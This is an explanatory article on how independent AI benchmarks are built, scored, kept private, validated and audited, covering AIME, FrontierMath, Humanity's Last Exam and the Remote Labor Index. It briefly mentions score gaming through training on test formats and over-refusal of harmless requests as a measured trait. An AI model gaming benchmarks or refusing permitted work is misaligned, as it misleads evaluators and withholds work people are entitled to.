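# Independent AI benchmarks: how they are built, kept secure, adopted and used to track AI capabilities

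## What an AI benchmark is and who makes them outside the labs

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. People use benchmarks to compare AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs to fix, or office work such as producing a spreadsheet. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a community of researchers typically chooses as its shared framework. Adoption matters because different groups can compare their scores only if they run the same test.

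Developers, the companies and groups that train models, write some benchmarks. Independent benchmarks come from universities, nonprofits, consortia and commercial evaluators that do not train the models they test.

### One item from prompt to score

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for US high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999. In the first problem of the 2025 AIME I, contestants had to find the sum of all bases *b* above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education site, gives a worked solution on its page *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1*. In base *b* the two numerals stand for *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7 only if it also divides 56. Because *b* is above 9, *b* + 7 must be above 16, and the only such divisors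 of 56 are 28 and 56. So *b* is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70, written 070.

In a benchmark, this problem is called an item, and 070 is its reference answer. The AIME 2025 benchmark consists of the 30 items in that year's two exam papers.

A harness is the software that gives items to a model and collects its responses. *AIME 2025*, a documentation page, describes a version of the test for Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK government. The harness sends each problem with an instruction to reason step by step and end with "ANSWER:" followed by the result. A scorer then extracts the final answer and marks it correct if it matches the reference answer and wrong otherwise. A metric combines the 30 marks into one number, here accuracy, the share of items correct.

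GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.2667 on this version, or 8 problems out of 30. The documentation gives a standard error of 0.0821, which measures how far the score would typically move with 30 other problems of the same kind. The formula is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)), with *p* = 0.2667 and *n* = 30. GPT-4o mini solved 3 of the 30. With only 30 problems, the gap between the two models is about 1.7 standard errors if their results are treated as independent, a little short of the usual threshold of two.

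The marking rule affects the score too. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, uses 45 mock AIME problems written by students. According to its *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, a second model judges whether the final answer agrees with the reference, and it can accept a correct answer that lacks the "ANSWER:" line. An exact-match scorer is stricter, so the same response could earn a point from one harness and nothing from another.

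A leaderboard ranks models by their scores. On Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, a leaderboard from a commercial evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stands first with 99.0%. (29 out of 30 would be 96.7%, so the figure must be an average over several attempts.)

The same small test illustrates three weaknesses that affect nearly all benchmarks. Contamination is the presence of test items, answers or close copies in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. The solution above is on a public web page, and any model that trained on a later copy of the web may have learned it. Gaming means raising a score without a matching rise in the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, a developer could train a model on thousands of imitation AIME problems until it excels at that format but is hardly better at other mathematics. Saturation occurs when the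 best models score near the top and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, less than one problem separates first place from third. The company has since dropped AIME 2025 and two other tests from its main index, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

### A short history

Shared tests of this kind go back to speech recognition in the 1980s. Critics had long accused the field of glamour and deceit. In 1986, Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and had all the participating groups use the same data and the same automatic metric (Liberman, 2010, *Fred Jelinek*). *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for an early round. Each system had to transcribe 100 recorded sentences, and a sentence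 counted as correct only if every word was right. Contractors could not tune their systems on the test sentences, but they could rerun the sentences to compare methods. Pallett noted that such heavy reuse "constitutes training on test material".

ImageNet did for computer vision what the DARPA tests had done for speech. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, its yearly challenge ran from 2010 to 2017, and the best-known task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, 118 of them dog breeds. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other methods by a wide margin. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits that result with starting the deep learning revolution.

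MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test for language models, appeared in 2020 with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. In 2022 a Stanford group released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which tested many models on the same broad range of tasks under the same conditions. Since 2024 the makers of new tests have turned to questions from specialists and to tasks for agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools such as a command line. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in its current main index, and models use tools in six of them.

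### The makers

Both companies and independent groups make AI benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their 2025 model announcements and looked up where the benchmarks' authors worked. Industry accounted for 43.9% of authors, academia for 39.0%, nonprofits for 10.1% and governments for 0.4%. Among benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3%. "Industry" includes both developers and companies that train no leading model, so these figures do not give the exact independent share.

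University groups typically produce a paper, a downloadable set of test items and the scoring code. MMLU came from a Berkeley-led team. SWE-bench, in which a model must fix reported bugs in real open-source software, came from Princeton.

Nonprofits are a more varied group:

- Epoch AI wrote FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and also tests models on other people's benchmarks.
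- METR studies how capable AI agents are at long technical tasks. Its latest report, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research itself.
- ARC Prize runs competitions around the ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing and has to work out the rule.
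- The Center for AI Safety produced Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions vetted by experts, together with the company Scale AI.

Among commercial evaluators, Scale AI sells training data to developers and also publishes leaderboards. Artificial Analysis runs models on dozens of tests and has written several of its own. One of these, AA-Briefcase, consists of 91 tasks modelled on office work, in which the model must produce files such as spreadsheets and memos. Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors to its website, who type in whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. It has no fixed items or reference answers, so it is a benchmark only in a loose sense. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached annualized revenue of $100 million. It is fair to ask of any commercial evaluator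 whether it can stay independent of its paying customers.

Consortia bring competitors together to agree on a common test. The main one is MLCommons, whose members include chip makers, AI companies and universities. Its MLPerf tests measure how fast hardware trains and runs models, and its AILuminate test grades how chat models respond to hazardous requests.

### Writing, running and ranking

Benchmarking an AI model involves writing the test items, running the model on them, and publishing its results alongside those of other models. One organization may do all three jobs or only some of them, although news reports often attribute a score to "the benchmark" as if a single organization were behind it.

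| Benchmark | Wrote the items | Ran the models | Published the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematical Association of America | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA | OpenAI | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis |
| MMLU | University researchers | Developers | Epoch AI |

The benchmark in the GDPval row is run independently, but a developer, OpenAI, chose what it tests. OpenAI wrote the tasks, which come from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis gives them to models in its own harness, with a command line and a web browser, and derives ratings from blind comparisons between pairs of outputs, according to its *AI Model Evaluations*.

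Epoch AI's benchmarking hub combines all these arrangements. It is an example of a benchmark suite, a set of benchmarks that one body runs and reports together. The hub opened in November 2024 with two tests, GPQA Diamond (science questions) and MATH Level 5 (school competition mathematics), and has since added many more. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks whose results feed the group's composite index, a single capability number for each model. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reported results for the remaining 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU.

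Only the 13 benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself are strictly a suite. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes how Epoch AI runs them in Inspect with consistent settings, tests most models several times (usually 16 times on GPQA Diamond), and stores the prompt, response and score for each question. Readers can open most of these records and see where a model went wrong. For the outside results, Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows less about the methods and trusts the leaderboards' owners to check submissions. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced Benchmark Reviews, Epoch AI's new project to audit the quality of benchmarks.

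### Why outsiders do this work

Epoch AI (2024) said it launched the hub because the field often relied on developers' own claims about their models. Developers have products to sell, and they decide which results to announce. Their choices also differ so much that readers can rarely compare results across companies. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% of the benchmarks in their collection appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only a single release. They counted press releases and company blogs, which are what most people read, and left out the longer technical documents, where the overlap may be greater.

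Scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the gap to evaluation settings and did not allege anything improper, but it could not identify the exact cause because published scores often omit the prompt and other settings. Epoch AI's score also depends on its settings, but it is useful for comparing models because Epoch AI tested other models under the same conditions.

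Benchmark makers outside the labs can test only the models they have access to, which excludes systems that developers keep for internal use. Good tests are also hard to make. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to build meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

### Open or hidden items

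Benchmark builders must also decide who may see the test items. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt notes that statistical theory called for keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. This worked surprisingly well for years. ImageNet's test images were public, yet the ranking of models on ImageNet largely held up on other datasets. But those earlier models learned from a known training set, whereas today's models learn from huge copies of the web, and evaluators usually cannot tell whether those copies included the test.

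When a test is published, any reader who knows some algebra can confirm that 070 is right, rerun the 30 problems and challenge a score. But developers can also train on the problems, by accident or on purpose. Hidden tests are much safer from this, and evaluators now tend to prefer them. Five of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index are private, and they carry 60% of its weight. With a hidden test, the public has to trust the owner to write sound questions and mark the answers fairly.

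That trust can be misplaced even when the owner is careful and honest. Epoch AI kept nearly all of FrontierMath's problems private, and its hub showed models' work on just 10 public ones. It now puts the first version's error rate at 43% for the three lower difficulty tiers and 40% for the top tier. Most people who quoted scores from that version had no way to find the errors.

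## Deciding what a benchmark should measure

An error-free benchmark can still mislead people if its name suggests a broader ability than its items measure. An AIME score records how many of 30 problems a model solved, but readers usually want to know something larger, such as whether the model is good at mathematics or would be useful to an engineer. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the benchmark is claimed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to assess tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

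### From items to claims

The larger claim requires the 30 problems to be a fair sample of some area of tasks, such as competition mathematics. Success in that area must depend on the ability in question, here mathematical reasoning, and that ability must matter outside the test.

The AIME tests only part of mathematical ability. Contestants work without calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. One problem about number bases, for example, reduces to finding the divisors of 56. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) points out that a score on such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The answers are also whole numbers below 1,000, so no problem requires a written proof.

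GSM8K, a set of school word problems, illustrates the second link. The GSM8K paper presents it as a way to probe informal reasoning, but a model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic. A model that reasons well but multiplies badly will get a low score. The paper's own model used a calculator to reduce this problem. Answer formats can interfere in the same way. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require structured output such as JSON, a data format with strict rules about brackets and commas, and a model can fail on the formatting even when it is right about the subject.

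The third link is the hardest to check, because someone has to try the models on real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI did this with tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's composite index, and none met the standard for employees.

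Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by how well people do. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for the test. However, one research group's routine tasks are a narrow sample of work.

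### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark authors deal with these problems. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Then 29 experts checked those by hand, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

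| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Took items only from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Drew at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
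| Reported uncertainty or ran statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The definitions are weaker than the first row suggests, because nearly half of them concerned ideas that researchers have not agreed on, such as harmlessness. The figure for statistics is the most worrying. On a 30-item test like the AIME, two models can differ by several problems through luck, and five out of six papers gave no estimate of how much luck was involved.

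These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The percentages also leave out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The last row counts papers whose authors argued that their test was valid, which doesn't establish that it was, and some of the tests in the other 46.6% may be sound.

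### Checking the labels against the rankings

Psychologists can check such arguments against data. A test has convergent validity if its results correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they correlate less strongly with those of tests of different abilities. For example, two reading tests should rank a class of pupils in much the same order, and those rankings should match a swimming test's less closely.

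In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and ran 53 models on them. Benchmark authors describe their aims in many ways, so the team sorted the benchmarks under 11 shared labels, four for capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven for aspects of safety, such as bias and refusal (declining harmful requests). The team then dropped eight benchmarks, four that barely separated the models and four in which answer formatting had distorted the rankings.

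For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they ranked the models on both and computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings. Without ties, this is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The correlation is 1 when both benchmarks put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The team averaged the correlations separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels.

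Capability benchmarks correlated well with each other whether or not they had the same label. Reasoning tests, for example, correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with other reasoning tests. Summarization was the only exception. One general factor may influence most of these scores, and the study did not control for it.

Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Among benchmarks labeled as testing refusal, bias or safety detection (recognizing unsafe content), many correlations between those with the same label were close to zero or negative. The same model could therefore do well on one bias test and badly on another.

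Two of the bias tests seem to be mislabeled. In a typical BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In DecodingTrust-Fair, the model must predict from a person's race, sex, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000, and it gets a lower score if its predictions differ between groups. Scores on this test correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias, by 0.14. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model that knows more about real income inequality may produce larger gaps between groups and so get a worse score.

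Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format also predicted similar rankings, about twice as strongly as a shared label did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the team instead grouped the tests only by whether a language model marked them, the effect of the label disappeared.

Some tests with different labels did measure different things. Over-refusal tests are designed to catch models that decline harmless requests, which refusal tests cannot detect. As expected, models that ranked high on one kind of test strongly tended to rank low on the other. The team also tried to predict individual answers, first from one ability score per model and then from a separate score for each test. For a refusal test paired with an over-refusal test, using separate scores raised the chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one by 0.062.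 For a knowledge test paired with a reasoning test, the gain was only 0.011.

Well-made safety tests can still correlate weakly, because prejudice takes many forms and two tests may each measure a real one. In that case the problem is the label, since a buyer who sees "bias" on both tests will expect them to agree. The study covered only tests with a single exchange and automatic marking, so it provides no evidence about benchmarks made of long projects.

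### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of that kind, the *Remote Labor Index*, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. They wanted to measure how much paid remote work AI agents can complete from start to finish, so they started from the third link and looked for work that somebody had already paid for.

The freelance marketplace Upwork sorts jobs into 64 categories. The team removed those that need physical labour, those whose results take time to appear (such as improving a site's search ranking), and those that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser. For the other 43, they hired freelancers and bought samples of past work at an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checks, they had 240 projects, most of them from Upwork, in 23 categories. They published 10 and kept 230 private.

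Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One brief asks for an animated advertisement of about a minute for a tree-care company, set to a voice-over. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633. The average time matched that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. This is good evidence for the first link, but it isn't conclusive, because the freelancers could offer only work they were willing and allowed to sell.

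Three judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The team had earlier tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every point and still look amateurish.

Judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable. Almost everything failed in 2025, and two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time by chance. The comparisons between pairs of AI agents are better evidence. In these, the judges had three options and agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and they chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

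All this is slow and expensive. A judgement takes 11.4 minutes on average, so grading one model takes three judges more than 130 hours in total, whereas a short script can mark 30 AIME answers in less than a second. Running the model adds to the time and cost. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives limits of 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. At those limits, a full run would cost $12,000, or $36,000 for Claude Fable 5.

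The Center for AI Safety tried to save on human judges by building an automated one. It tuned this judge until it passed about 3% of older models' work, as human judges had. But the automated judge passed far too much of newer models' work: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this, and current models are still weak at operating such software. Even so, the automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90.

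When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Two other agents each completed one fewer. Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Claude Fable 5.2, released that November, at 41.3% at high effort and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate. The formula used for the AIME gives a standard error of about 3 points for the 41.3%, so luck in the choice of projects cannot explain Fable 5.2's lead.

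Better models explain only part of the rise since 2025, because the agents were also given more help. The original budget was $30 per project. By mid-2026 the agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticized each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

The benchmark leaves out tutoring, project management and other jobs that depend on talking to clients or colleagues, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work either. The time a project takes a professional is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Models tested by mid-2026 succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents could do hours of coding work in minutes but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

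### The case for narrow tests

Moritz Hardt, who wrote a book on benchmarks, calls open test sets "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. Crude tests have driven much progress, and there are good reasons to keep using them.

One is the time and computing a benchmark takes. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on graphics chips, along with other work, to collect results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Judging that many models on the Remote Labor Index alone would take some 7,000 hours. Tests that are quick to run are also easy to repeat. Epoch AI can run a model 16 times on GPQA Diamond and average the scores to reduce the effect of chance, but 16 runs of the Remote Labor Index would be impractical.

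Narrow tests can also rank models well even when the tests' names misdescribe what they measure. If knowledge tests and reasoning tests put models in much the same order, a developer choosing between two versions of a model can use whichever test is cheaper to run. Similarly, the automated judge in the Remote Labor Index gave scores that were too high by a factor of two or three, yet its ranking was nearly right. A ranking is enough to pick the better model, but not to establish whether that model can do the job an employer needs done.

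Sometimes a more modest name would solve the problem. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, although training on its problems has probably inflated later scores. They object to describing a test of "math problems" as a test of "logical reasoning".

This defence is much weaker for safety, where tests with the same label often rank models differently. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. Customers who use it to choose the least prejudiced model may instead be choosing the one that reasons best.

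## Writing test items and checking their answers

After deciding what to measure, benchmark makers need items with correct answers. This is easy for questions at the level of the AIME, because thousands of teachers could check each answer. But leading models now solve nearly everything at that level, so many new benchmarks consist of questions that only a few specialists can answer. Few people can notice when the reference answer to such a question is wrong.

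### Recruiting the writers

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI wanted Humanity's Last Exam to cover dozens of subjects, so they invited experts anywhere to submit questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed. Most of the final questions won no money, so the reward for many writers was co-authorship.

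Epoch AI had research mathematicians write the problems for FrontierMath, with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The first three difficulty tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Epoch AI completed the 300 problems in the first three tiers in February 2025 and the 50 in Tier 4 that June, according to systems-analysis.ru.

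A smaller project relied on personal contacts. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked physicists they knew for the hardest problems in their own areas and collected 50. The contributors are among the paper's authors. (One of the project's two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, so it isn't wholly independent of developers.)

### Rules for an item

A question for Humanity's Last Exam must have one clear answer that experts in the field accept and that a web search won't turn up. The writer must also supply a worked solution. The organizers ruled out open-ended questions and matters of opinion so that software could mark the answers. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer.

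A model answers a FrontierMath question by submitting a small Python function rather than choosing from a list of options. The function must return the answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression, within 30 seconds. Questions can therefore have answers that are far too long or complicated to guess.

Physics fits these rules less well, because the natural answer is often a formula, which can be written in many ways. Chandra and colleagues changed such questions so that the answers were numbers. One contributor asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into photons inside a solid. The organizers added values for the refractive index, the axion's speed and other quantities, and asked for the rate at two specific axion masses.

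Writers also need a question that is new but whose answer they already know. The physicists often changed something in a calculation from one of their recent papers. For example, one problem is based on a calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime, but requires the result in four dimensions. An author of the original paper took about a day to adapt the calculation, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that another expert working without AI would have taken several days.

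### Trial runs and expert review

Humanity's Last Exam tested draft questions on leading models before any reviewer saw them. A question went to reviewers only if the models failed it, with a slightly looser rule for multiple-choice questions to allow for lucky guesses. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached reviewers.

Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant subjects then went over these questions in two rounds. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, and its writer could revise it. In the second, organizers and reviewers chose the final set from the questions with good ratings. The reviewers' main job was to make sure each question followed the rules, and they did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

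The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) had 3,000 questions. The organizers then ran a bug bounty, inviting the public to report errors, and audited the benchmark themselves. It now has 2,500 questions.

Epoch AI had another mathematician review each FrontierMath problem. When it announced the benchmark in November 2024, it said that a further review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20, a rate comparable to other major benchmarks. Some benchmark makers spend much longer on review. Experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each of the 71 research-level physics challenges in CritPt, according to Epoch AI.

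### How filtering collects wrong answers

Testing draft questions on models and discarding the ones they solve saves reviewers a great deal of time, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. When the reference answer is wrong, a model's correct answer doesn't match it, so the question stays in.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft items have a wrong reference answer, and that only items a model is marked wrong on are kept. If the model solves 90% of the 950 sound items, it fails 95 of them. If it is also marked wrong on all 50 flawed items, 145 items are kept, and 50 of those, or about 34%, are flawed.

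In general, if *e* is the share of drafts with errors and *s* is the share of sound drafts that the model solves, the flawed share of the survivors is *e*/(*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)). With *e* at 5%, it rises steeply as models improve:

| Sound drafts the model solves | Flawed share of the drafts it fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

The assumption that a model never matches the reference answer on a flawed question is a little too strong. A model may make the same mistake as the writer, or guess which reading of an ambiguous question the writer had in mind. If it matches the reference answer on a fifth of the flawed drafts, the share of flawed questions falls from 34% to 30%. Later review also helps. Starting from 34%, if reviewers catch half of the flawed questions and throw out no sound ones, 21% of the remaining questions are still flawed.

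For Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of attempts got past the models. If 5% of all attempts had a wrong answer, and all of those got past the models, about 27% of the questions that reached reviewers had a wrong answer. This estimate is rough because the drafts' true error rate is unknown and a writer could try several versions of one question. Repeated tries may also have added errors, since one way to make models fail is to make the question ambiguous.

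The same arithmetic applies to a finished benchmark. As models get better, more of their remaining "mistakes" are really mistakes in the answer key.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, found that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis and then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

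Phan and colleagues, who made the benchmark, replied with lower figures. They estimated that experts disagreed with the answers to 15.4% of the public questions, and to about 18% of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions they reviewed in response to FutureHouse's criticism. They argue that some disagreement is normal in such fields. That is fair for medicine, but a question on which qualified experts disagree is still a poor test item. If the answer key is wrong on 18% of questions, a perfect expert would score about 82%, and a model that scored much higher would probably have learned the key's wrong answers.

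An audit by physicists, most of them at Yale, found many more problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and selected the 98 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Specialists in each subfield then looked for the cause of each failure. The question or its reference answer was at fault in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 4, and the model had made a real mistake in only 8.

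After the team removed the 86 flawed questions and regraded the answers, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Almost all of the rise came from removing questions, since the model got about 95 of 202 right before and 91 of 116 after. Some rise was inevitable because the auditors had looked only at questions this model failed. The results for other models are better evidence because their failures did not affect which questions were audited. Claude Fable 5 rose from 47.0% to 75.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41.0% to 64.9%, and the ranking of the three models did not change.

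At least 43% of the physics questions were flawed by this count, far above the makers' figure of 15.4% for the whole benchmark. Physics questions may be worse than those in other subjects, but the two counts also used different standards. Ansari and colleagues rejected any question that left out an assumption the reader needed and could not infer, even if the writer's answer was right under that assumption.

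### Version 2 of FrontierMath

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. After people had checked the problems thoroughly, Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June. It had corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the lower tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) and left 338 in the benchmark.

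This is about eight times the error rate that Epoch AI reported in 2024. The likely reason is that reviewers could not reliably check problems that take hours or days to solve. Filtering can't explain much of the difference. Models solved less than 2% of the problems when the benchmark appeared, so there were hardly any easy, sound problems for a filter to remove.

Scores rose on the corrected version of FrontierMath, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This makes sense if the flawed problems lowered most models' scores by about the same amount. The errors mattered more to people using FrontierMath to judge how far AI was from solving such problems than to people comparing models. If correct answers to all 147 flawed problems were marked wrong, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only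 58% on the first version.

Longer review can still miss flaws in questions. Ansari and colleagues found defects in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges they checked, even though experts had spent an average of 40 hours on each challenge. One challenge is to find the lowest energy of a small grid of interacting spins. Two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, and the question doesn't specify which to use. A specialist who always uses the same convention could read the question many times without noticing the omission.

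### Automated auditing

Expert audits are slow and expensive, so several groups have tried giving the work to AI. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs only a benchmark's name and web address. One AI agent downloads the files and records where each task's instructions, tests and answers are. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads them and uses a fixed checklist to look for unclear instructions, missing tools or files, and faulty grading, including wrong reference answers. For each finding, it must cite the supporting file and suggest a fix. A problem is minor if someone with enough expertise could work around it, and major if it makes the task unsolvable.

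The team ran this auditor on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major problems was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety (42.2%). The mathematics figure may be too low because in this run the auditor read each task without seeing how models had handled it, and a wrong answer to a hard problem is difficult to spot by reading.

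To measure false alarms, human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings, drawn from 12 well-known benchmarks. They judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. If that holds for the other benchmarks, the auditor correctly identified, at least in part, a major problem in about 19% to 23% of all tasks.

The auditor also misses problems. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that models carry out on a command line, had made their own list of repairs for 21 issues. A version of the auditor that could also read records of earlier model runs found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. It also flagged two tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had independently identified as having unreliable grading.

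Since the false alarms and the misses partly cancel out, 25.7% is a reasonable rough estimate for benchmarks as a group. The auditor's verdict on any particular task is much less reliable, and a benchmark maker who deleted everything the auditor flagged would lose many good items. When Wang and colleagues deleted the flagged tasks from several coding and agent benchmarks, some models changed places in the ranking, whereas the ranking on FrontierMath barely changed.

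### When a model disputes the answer

A more direct way to check an answer is to have a strong model solve the problem again. This happened by accident with TheoPhysEval. The benchmark kept problems that models could solve so that the set would be representative, which should have avoided the effect of filtering. GPT-6 Astra still seemed to get several problems wrong. When the organizers asked the expert contributors about these problems, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every such case.

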